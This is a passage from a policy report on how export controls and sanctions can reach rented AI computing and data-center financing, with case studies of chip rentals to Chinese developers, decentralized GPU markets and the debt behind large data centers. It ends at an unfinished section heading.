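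## Can payments for rented computing be traced and stopped?

A Chinese developer that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them abroad. Engineers in Shanghai, for example, can log in to a data center in Jakarta without any chips entering China. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

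Renters pay repeatedly, so the authorities have more chances to notice the payments than with a single chip purchase. But the payer and the payee are often both foreign, and a third company may act as an intermediary.

### Who pays whom

A typical arrangement has four steps:

1. A server maker sells machines to a data-center company in a country such as Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.
2. The data-center company installs them and rents out the capacity, either directly or to a reseller.
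3. The reseller signs a contract with the Chinese developer and collects the rent.
4. The developer's engineers use the chips from China.

American companies and banks are most likely to appear in the first step. By the third step, a Chinese company may be paying a Singaporean one in any currency they agree on.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access this way to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. The server company Aivres sold the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat 32 racks of 72 chips each for about $100 million, or some $43,000 per chip. Aivres had found INF Tech as the customer before Indosat bought anything, so it knew who would use the machines. But a bank handling Indosat's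 payment would have seen a phone company making a routine purchase of servers.

The Commerce Department's BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but did not list Aivres, its American affiliate, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026). Aivres could still buy from Nvidia. If the United States had instead imposed blocking sanctions on Inspur, the parent company, the 50 percent rule could have covered Aivres automatically.

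In Japan, a reseller hides the customer's name from almost everyone. Datasection, a Tokyo company that runs AI data centers, earned 30.5 billion yen (roughly $200 million) from its data centers in the year to March 2026. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that nearly all of it came through one reseller, NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the final customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Press reports identify it as Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

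Datasection and its partner also signed a three-year, $800 million agreement for a data center in Sydney, according to a press report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is about $22 million a month if spread evenly. The first 10,000 B300 chips cost $521 million. If the contract covered only those chips, the rent would be about $3 per chip-hour, but the plan is for tens of thousands of chips, so the real price is probably lower. Datasection says it uses a partner to protect client data, and Tencent says its use of cloud services is transparent and legal, but Datasection's bank would mostly see one Tokyo company paying another.

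The largest known example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A lender's claim on collateral isn't ownership, so blocking sanctions on Alibaba would not have extended to Megaspeed under the 50 percent rule.

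Megaspeed also shows how a buyer can satisfy a seller's checks. Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals, according to 정. Megaspeed's founders built it on the overseas arm of a Chinese game company, so it looked more established than the six-month-old Palm Row. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Yet the company's reported imports of Nvidia chips continued until November 2025, and its Malaysian affiliate was buying from Aivres.

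Some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China. Nvidia at first couldn't find about 50,000 of the 136,000, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Renting and smuggling can look identical on a bank statement, because in both cases a Southeast Asian cloud company buys servers and receives money from China.

### What the cloud company knows and the bank doesn't

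A cloud company bills by the chip and the hour, so it must measure exactly what a bank would have to guess.

| Question | Cloud company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The account holder, plus the internet addresses of the people who log in | The payer's name, which may be a reseller's |
| How many chips, and which type? | Knows | Can only estimate from the amount |
| When did the customer use them? | Knows to the minute | Sees the date of payment |
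| Is the customer training a model? | Can often infer it | Can't tell |
| Who is behind the customer? | Knows only if it asks | May know for its own customer, from the account papers |

The cloud company can often recognize training without reading the customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange data. Chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. A customer could disguise the pattern, but only by wasting computing time it is paying for.

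Resellers weaken this advantage. If Datasection's contract is with NauNau, its billing records will carry NauNau's name, although Datasection evidently knows who the real customer is. A data-center operator that leases whole machines and lets the tenant install its own software may see little besides power use and network traffic. A company that earns $22 million a month from one client also has little reason to question that client closely unless the law requires it.

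### Why renting used to be legal

In January 2009, the Commerce Department's BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice made sense for a rule about shipping goods, at a time when nobody was training frontier models. But it later meant that a Malaysian data center could legally rent chips to a customer in Shenzhen who could not have imported them.

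The chips' owner had to be non-Chinese. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Commerce Department's BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiaries are located. This helps explain why Tencent would rent from a Japanese company rather than build its own data center in Osaka.

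In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, contact details, IP addresses and means of payment, including bank account numbers or cryptocurrency wallets. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis for the proposal was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the basis for most US sanctions.

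The payment details would have been especially valuable because investigators could have used them to trace a suspicious bank account to the computing it paid for, or a training run to the account that paid for it. But President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, and the department doesn't seem to have issued a final version of the customer checks. The proposal also covered only American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to an Indonesian company that owned its servers, such as Indosat.

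On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, alongside its decision to drop the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)). The statement warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew that a Chinese customer's model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial work, such as training a shopping assistant for Alibaba. Few customers would disclose that they were working for military intelligence, so it probably affected only those careless enough to reveal it.

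### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of controlled technology over a network (summarized in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill a month earlier. The sponsors of the Senate bill point out that the 2018 export-control statute doesn't explicitly address remote access (Senator McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). The Senate has not passed either version.

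The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Unlike mandatory reporting by banks, this system would depend on the companies that are already careful.

### The rule of November 2026

In August 2026, before the Senate acted, officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and it was unclear whether it could police cloud deals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

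Its new rule, in force since November 19, avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of remote access to them. BIS (Commerce)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run.

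The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed. To calculate it, multiply the speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

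A data center can therefore provide about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a license under this part of the rule. INF Tech's 2,304 chips are Blackwells, which are faster than H100s, but even 2,304 H100s would be about three times the threshold.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Treasury officials could have imposed financial sanctions on the same companies, but they chose an export control, perhaps because a chip supplier can stop a delivery more reliably than a bank can recognize a payment for rented computing.

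The rule has two apparent gaps. First, it applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States, though the Remote Access Security Act could. Second, buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the separate license requirement for the five countries with a high risk of smuggling, as long as the supplier reports the sales. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites CBS News reporting that Nvidia has sold its most advanced chips to nominally American companies under Chinese control.

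Lawyers may also contest how far the rule reaches. When a data center rents chips it already owns to a new customer, the chips don't move, so a judge might doubt that this counts as a transfer of goods. Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deals. An act of Congress would remove much of this uncertainty.

### What would a large training run look like on a bill?

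Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s for 94 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, near the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assumed:

5,000 chips × 24 hours × 94 days × $2.50 = $28.2 million

If the run achieves a quarter of the chips' peak speed, it performs about 10^25 calculations. The developer would pay around $9 million a month.

A government could require cloud companies or banks to report any customer who spends more than $1 million a month on AI computing. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that rents about 555 chips running continuously, and this developer would spend nine times the limit. Many innocent customers would also exceed it. MiniMax's research computing would come to about 12 times the limit, and a company that serves a popular chatbot could easily exceed it without training anything. The limit would also weaken as computing got cheaper. If the price per calculation fell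 by half, a developer could train a model twice as large for the same money.

The developer could easily split the bill by opening ten accounts under ten company names and renting 500 chips through each, at $900,000 a month per account. Ten banks might each see a small technology company paying for cloud services, and none would have reason to file a report.

If all ten accounts were at one data center, its operator could still detect the scheme, because the 5,000 chips would have to exchange data constantly, which ten supposedly unrelated customers don't normally do. The developer might therefore spread the chips across seven data centers with about 715 H100s each, all below the 12-million threshold. The new rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. That should cover a company that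 divides one customer's work among its own buildings. It is less clear whether it covers a customer that itself links chips rented from seven unrelated companies, each of which knows only about its own 715.

A useful reporting rule would therefore count chips and hours instead of dollars, and require the cloud company to identify the real user behind a reseller. The new rule already moves toward this by requiring overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News. Payment records would then help connect accounts. If one parent company in Hangzhou funded all ten tenants, the tenants' banks would have records of it, although some of those banks might be in China.

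### Cutting off a tenant

A cloud company can close an account in minutes, cutting the customer off from every chip it was using. A chip seller cannot shut off chips it has already sold, and the buyer can run them for years. This is the best argument for paying attention to rental, even though the payments are hard to trace.

Blocking a customer's payments cuts off its computing more slowly than closing its cloud account. By the time a bank blocks the payment for January, the customer has already used January's computing, and the cloud company may keep serving it for a while in the hope of being paid. A customer who has paid in advance wouldn't be affected until that money ran out. Officials would do better to order the cloud company to close the account and use the threat of sanctions to make it comply.

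American cloud companies would have to obey a blocking order against their customer. Foreign ones might not, but they need more Nvidia chips, and the November rule uses this dependence. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A company that planned to keep buying chips would probably give up the customer.

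Early reports suggest the threat works. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The banks were not under any financial sanction, but they apparently saw that a borrower without chips or customers might not repay them. The figures cover only about the first two weeks, and companies may revive the delayed deals if licenses are approved.

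Cutting off a customer also has limits. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a developer that loses its chips in week eight can continue from that point elsewhere if it has kept a copy and finds other chips. Advance notice helps developers prepare. Chinese companies were already rushing to secure Nvidia capacity overseas a few days before the rule appeared, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

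This kind of pressure does not work for chips inside China. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, anyone who read them could see the rental, but no American bank or cloud company could stop it.

### Renting from strangers with tokens

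A developer could also try to avoid both banks and cloud companies. On decentralized marketplaces such as Akash, io.net and Render, people and small companies rent out spare GPUs in exchange for cryptocurrency tokens. On Akash, a rental works roughly like this:

1. The renter publishes an order on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It states the type and number of chips and the highest price the renter will pay.
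2. Owners of suitable machines bid, and the renter chooses one.
3. The renter's deposit goes into escrow, an account that the marketplace's software controls.
4. The renter sends the program directly to the owner's machine, outside the ledger.
5. The software releases the payment a little at a time while the machine runs. If the deposit runs out, the rental ends.

Render began as a service for 3D graphics, and io.net groups GPUs from many owners into clusters. Payment details differ, but all three use software in place of a cloud company's billing department.

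Unlike a bank's records, the ledger is public. Anyone can see which wallet paid which owner, how much and when, and on Akash also what kind of chips the renter ordered. But a wallet is a string of characters with no name attached, and one person can create thousands. The ledger also doesn't record which program the renter ran, so it can't show whether they were training a model or running a game server.

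The people behind a token payment can usually be identified where tokens are exchanged for ordinary money. The renter typically gets tokens from an exchange, and the owner of the GPUs needs local currency to pay the electricity bill. Exchanges in the United States and many other countries must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. OFAC has included cryptocurrency wallets on its sanctions list since 2018, and Americans may not deal with those wallets. Some marketplaces also accept stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value against the dollar. Circle, the American issuer of the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins in a wallet, which makes a USDC payment easier to interrupt than a yuan transfer between two Chinese banks.

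A Chinese developer would also face legal risk at home, because the Chinese government declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal in 2021. It would probably use an offshore company and an exchange that does little to check its customers.

These marketplaces are also very small. Akash's users spent roughly $1 million a quarter on rentals in 2025. The $28.2 million training run would equal about seven years of spending at that rate, or more than eight months if Akash had since grown tenfold. Prices would jump, and everyone watching the ledger would notice. Counts of available GPUs are a poor guide to capacity because owners have an incentive to exaggerate. In April 2024, io.net discovered that someone had registered large numbers of GPUs that didn't exist, apparently to collect rewards.

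### Training over scattered machines

Even if a marketplace had enough chips, the connections between them would be too slow for ordinary training. In ordinary training, the chips each process some data and then combine their results before the next step, which may be only seconds later. A model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that much data takes about 19 minutes over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, compared with about three seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data center.

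Researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send a compressed summary of the changes. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, is among the largest trained this way so far. Its organizers let strangers contribute GPUs over the internet and rewarded them with tokens.

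A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run as six calculations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. Covenant-72B used about 1.1 trillion fragments:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 calculations

That is about a twentieth of the computing used in the $28.2 million run, and less than a two-hundredth of that used in the largest runs at leading companies, which had passed 10^26 by 2025. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22, so the record for scattered runs grew roughly eightfold in a year and a half. At that pace, they would reach 10^25 around mid-2028, but they would need far more volunteers or money.

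A limit on frontier training would probably not need to address token marketplaces for now, but a limit low enough to cover Covenant-72B would. The more serious use of these methods would be to connect a few professional data centers. Seven sites with 715 chips each would have much better connections than volunteers would, and the developer could pay each site an ordinary monthly bill in conventional currency.

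## How far does data-center construction depend on dollars and US investors?

Morgan Stanley expects spending on AI infrastructure to total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. About $1.5 trillion of that would come from outside investors, including $800 billion from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers rather than banks or public bond markets.

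Lenders often commit money a year or more before any chip is running, so a government that could stop the loans could act early. American lenders would have to obey a blocking order, but the order would stop a foreign project only if the project couldn't borrow elsewhere.

### How a large data center gets its money

A typical project goes through five stages:

1. A developer, known as the sponsor, secures a site with enough electricity and puts in some of its own money.
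2. The sponsor sets up a special-purpose vehicle. If the project fails, lenders can usually claim only what the vehicle owns.
3. A technology company signs a long lease.
4. Banks or private-credit funds make a construction loan and release it in stages as the building goes up.
5. Once the tenant is paying rent, the vehicle repays that loan by selling long-term bonds or asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of rents or similar income. Insurers and pension funds buy many of them.

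The lease matters most, because the rent repays the debt. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that many projects depend on a single tenant that may be able to cancel if construction runs late. A tenant with a weaker credit rating may need someone else to guarantee the rent. For example, the developer TeraWulf plans to build a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky for Anthropic, using about $5 billion from bonds and $1 billion of its own money. The leases are worth about $19 billion over 20 years, and Google is guaranteeing the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating, according to Faisal's *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (2026).

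These lenders learn far more about a project than a bank that clears a wire transfer. They review the lease, the power supply and the budget before lending, so they know who will use the building and roughly how many chips it can run. They often control the cash after lending. According to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*, the tenant in many of the riskier bond deals pays rent into a "lockbox", an account controlled by an independent trustee who sets money aside for the debt first. A government with authority over the trustee could stop the rent from reaching the developer.

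### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a huge data-center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the project and Meta kept 20%. The funds invested through a vehicle called Beignet Investor, which raised about $27 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity. PIMCO, an American bond manager, bought about $18 billion of the bonds, which are in dollars and mature in 2049.

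Meta will rent the finished campus, and the rent will repay the bondholders. The initial leases last only four years, although Meta can extend them. Few investors would lend until 2049 on a four-year lease alone, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to pay the owners for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, provided the cap was at least that high.

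According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Meta describes payments under this guarantee as "not probable" and records no liability for them in its accounts. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The technology company typically holds a minority stake, commits to a long lease and offers guarantees, while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

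The US government could stop Hyperion with a direct order to Meta, so it would hardly need sanctions. The split between tenant, owner and lenders matters more for projects abroad, where all three may come from different countries.

### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave, the GPU rental company, borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. It raised $2.6 billion this way in August 2026. If the loan covered the full price, it would buy about 46,000 H200 chips at $450,000 per eight-chip server. In late November, CoreWeave was reportedly marketing a new $4.3 billion loan through Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) gives the proposed interest rate as 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark.

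In this type of loan, a CoreWeave subsidiary typically owns the chips and holds the customer's contract. Lenders release money as CoreWeave buys the servers, and the customer's payments go toward interest and repayment before CoreWeave can take any profit. The loan has to be fairly short because chips lose value much faster than buildings. Cleary Gottlieb puts a chip's average life at around seven years but notes that some expect as little as three.

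CoreWeave's rate looks low. Private-credit funds charge AI companies an average of 6.2 points above the benchmark, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). On $4.3 billion, the difference between that average and CoreWeave's rate would be about $127 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the average loan in the paper's data is only $169 million, but lenders probably accept a lower rate from CoreWeave partly because Meta will be paying.

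Lenders who take chips as collateral need to know how many there are, which model they are and where they are. This makes these loans among the most visible payments in the AI industry, at least to the lender. Chip makers may also know the terms, since they sometimes help a customer borrow by guaranteeing the chips' future value (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)).

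### How much debt is there?

Published totals range from $100 billion to $4 trillion, mainly because they count different things.

The narrowest figures cover bonds sold by hyperscalers, the largest cloud and technology companies. The Bank for International Settlements puts their 2025 sales at over $100 billion. Mellon's *Record-Breaking AI-Related Debt Issuance in 2025* (2025) gives about $121 billion for the year up to December. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double, to over $305 billion in 2026 (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). These totals probably leave out vehicles such as Beignet.

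The Federal Reserve, using a broader measure, counted more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing issued by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The count includes public bonds and those sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade bonds that the borrower hasn't registered for sale to the public. It excludes private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, in which a borrower sells debt directly to selected investors. A separate market estimate for 2026 is $599 billion, but EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cautions that the two measures differ in coverage. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the size of the private market.

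Aldasoro and his colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimate that private-credit funds have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI companies. They count borrowers that the data firm PitchBook lists under AI, big data or cloud technology. The total may therefore include loans to companies that own no chips, and it may miss loans to companies set up to own data centers, which PitchBook might list under real estate.

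The totals in the trillions are largely commitments to pay later, so banks have not yet had payments to examine for most of this money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Federal Reserve found that seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, had more than $3 trillion of commitments outside their debt. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated that figure from company filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that haven't started, $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts and $115 billion of guarantees.

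The Federal Reserve's $680 billion figure leaves out private placements, so the official data are incomplete. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides", according to Lichtenberg. Stefanescu's *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) covers the central bank's ongoing work to add private credit to its record of who owes money to whom. Better totals would help economists more than sanctions officials, who need to know who each borrower is and where each data center is located.

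Authorities can still find out about a private loan. The money normally passes through a bank, and investigators can demand the contract from an American fund if they know which one to ask. US banking supervisors may also see this lending indirectly, because the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private-credit vehicles and others involved in the construction boom.

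### The Norwegian project

There seems to be no published figure for how much data-center finance outside the United States is in dollars or comes from American lenders. A project in Tydal, Norway, shows how many American companies can be involved in a site abroad.

Volta Infra, a London startup, agreed in August 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing in Norway for $10 billion over six years. Bitdeer, a bitcoin-mining company, is providing the data center under a 16-year lease worth $4.7 billion. Two American venture capital firms, a16z and Altimeter, led a $300 million investment in Volta, which was seven months old. Nvidia and Dell also invested, according to 钟 (2026), in *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168.

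Later that month, JPMorgan was sounding out lenders for a $5 billion debt package (Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*). The debt came to market in October with high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw these terms as signs that lenders were nervous.

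The contracts help explain why. Anthropic pays Volta an average of about $1.67 billion a year, and Volta's rent to Bitdeer averages about $294 million. That leaves nearly $1.4 billion a year for electricity, staff, interest and repayment, so Volta could plausibly repay $5 billion within six years. But it would still owe Bitdeer rent for ten years after Anthropic's contract ended. Even if Volta put its entire $300 million into Tydal, about 94% of the project's funding would be borrowed, compared with 90% for Beignet, whose tenant is far richer.

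The debt is almost certainly in dollars, because Anthropic is American and both Nvidia's chip sales and all the published amounts are in dollars. It is unclear who ultimately provided the loan. Norway's sovereign wealth fund would not have been an alternative because it invests only outside Norway.

### Other projects in Europe, the Gulf and Malaysia

The table compares Volta with six other borrowers. The last column is a judgment based on who has already provided money and how much the borrower needs.

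| Borrower and location | Known lenders or investors | Currency | Could it do without American money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, Norway | JPMorgan arranging $5 billion of debt; American venture firms among the shareholders | Almost certainly dollars | Probably not at this size |
| Nscale, Europe | $1.4 billion chip-backed loan from funds including PIMCO and Blue Owl | Dollars | Perhaps, at a higher cost |
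| Mistral, France | $830 million from seven banks, including BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC and MUFG | Announced in dollars | Yes, for a loan of this size |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Emirati state-linked investors; Microsoft holds a minority stake | Unclear | Yes |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The country's sovereign wealth fund; up to $1.2 billion from a state infrastructure fund | Announced in dollars | Yes |
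| DayOne, Malaysia | Bank financing of more than 15 billion ringgit, about $3.5 billion | Announced in ringgit, though some may be in dollars | Probably |
| Megaspeed, Malaysia | A reported loan from Alibaba | Unclear | Probably, with Chinese lenders |

Nscale, a British company that rents out GPUs, borrowed from some of the same American funds that financed Hyperion. Mistral, the French AI developer, borrowed mainly from European banks for its data center near Paris. Mistral had advantages that Volta lacked, including a well-known name at home and a French state bank among its lenders. Its loan was also only a sixth as large as Volta's.

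Gulf states have plenty of money and need American chips. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI will use. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, but that would pay for only about 3% of a one-gigawatt center, which Epoch AI says typically costs $44 billion. Gulf investors also put money into American data centers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined BlackRock, Nvidia and others in a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer.

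Borrowing in dollars is convenient for Gulf companies because the Emirati dirham and the Saudi riyal are pegged to the dollar. An Emirati bank can lend dollars without an American lender, but it generally needs a US correspondent bank to pay a server maker in California, so OFAC could still interrupt that payment. Refusing American credit to Gulf data-center projects would achieve much less than refusing them chips or dollar payments.

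Malaysia matters more for sanctions on Chinese developers, since Chinese internet companies are important tenants there. A local bank can lend ringgit to pay for land, concrete and electricians, and none of those payments needs to go through an American bank. But most of a center's cost is hardware. If the chips come from an American supplier, someone has to convert ringgit into dollars to pay for them, so authorities can stop the payment for servers more easily than the payments for construction. A center that used Huawei chips could avoid that conversion, especially if Chinese banks lent it yuan.

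### Needing American money or preferring it

Whether a project needs American investors depends largely on the size of its loan. International banking standards generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of the bank's core capital. A bank with $20 billion of core capital could therefore lend at most $5 billion to one project.

Suppose a company wants to build a $44 billion center and, like Beignet, borrows 90% of the money, or about $40 billion. Eight such banks would have to lend up to their limits to cover the loan. Careful banks would lend well below their limits, so the company might need 20 or more. PIMCO alone bought $18 billion of Beignet's bonds. Few markets outside the United States have investors who can buy that much, and a private company without government backing would struggle to replace them.

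A smaller project has more financing options. Borrowing the same 90% of Epoch AI's $14 billion figure for the building, cooling and electrical equipment would require about $12.6 billion, which three banks could provide by lending up to their limits. A government or a rich parent company could then pay for the chips from its own funds.

Other projects use American money mainly because it is cheap. If losing access to it raised the interest rate by three percentage points, a company with $40 billion of debt would pay an extra $1.2 billion a year. That would add about 14% to the $8.5 billion annual cost of a one-gigawatt center. A company that rents out chips at a small profit might cancel the project, but a government that saw AI as a matter of national security would probably pay.

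A data center can also depend on the United States through its tenant. Volta's lenders rely on Anthropic's $10 billion contract, just as Beignet's rely on Meta's rent. If Anthropic withdrew, foreign lenders would have as much reason to worry as American ones. A data center in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company doesn't depend on the United States in this way, as long as its lenders trust the tenant to pay.

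The supply of chips affects lenders in a similar way, which probably explains why banks paused loans in Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule. For projects that can borrow at home, control over chips may therefore give Washington more influence over lenders than control over American credit does.

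## What happens to a building project when its owner is sanctioned?

When a project's owner comes under blocking sanctions, lending for construction can stop the same day. US law forbids American lenders to pay out any more of the loan, and the loan agreement usually lets foreign lenders stop too. The project may continue if other lenders will fund it and suppliers will still sell it equipment.

### Sanctions clauses in a loan agreement

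Before lending, banks ask the borrower for *representations*, which are statements of fact. These usually include a statement that neither the borrower nor its owners are under sanctions. If the loan is paid out in stages, the borrower often has to repeat these statements with each request for money. CoreWeave's *Term Loan Credit Agreement* includes a standard form for such requests.

If a statement in the loan agreement is no longer true, the lenders can refuse to make the next payment. Bankers call this a *drawstop*. Many British loan agreements now require confirmation at each payment that the money will not breach sanctions, according to Blake Morgan's *What is the LMA guidance on sanctioned lenders in syndicated loan transactions*.

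An *illegality clause* requires a borrower to repay a lender's share of money already lent if the law no longer allows that lender to keep its share of the loan. The wording in Law Insider's *Sanctions; Illegality Clause Samples* also applies when a sanctions authority has warned the lender in writing of penalties. A Singaporean bank could use this wording after a written threat of secondary sanctions, even if Singapore's own law allowed the loan.

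A false representation or broken promise about sanctions is usually a *default*. The lenders may then demand immediate repayment of everything lent so far and cancel the rest of the loan, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions clauses in facility agreements*. The law firm Bracewell (2024), writing about a case where the lender is sanctioned instead, notes that such a default gives every lender the right to refuse further payments.

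American lenders have to stop funding the project, regardless of what the loan contract allows. Under one sanctions program, *31 C.F.R. § 584.408* bars US financial institutions from performing existing credit agreements with a blocked person. Under the Iran rules, *§ 560.317 Credits or loans* counts each payment from an existing credit line as a loan, so a bank can't justify a payment by arguing that it promised the money before the sanctions.

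The same law makes it hard for lenders to get their money back. Under the eCFR, blocked property may not be "transferred, paid, exported, withdrawn, or otherwise dealt in". Some programs also expressly prohibit setoffs, in which a bank takes a borrower's deposit to reduce what the borrower owes (Code of Federal Regulations, *31 CFR Part 526*). A lender can therefore have a contractual right to immediate repayment that US law forbids it to accept.

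The debt remains even when sanctions stop the payments. Allen & Overy's *Still sanctioned* describes an English case in which a bank stopped paying a lender whose owner had come under US sanctions. The Court of Appeal held that the bank was not in default but still owed the money.

### A $5 billion data center, 40% complete

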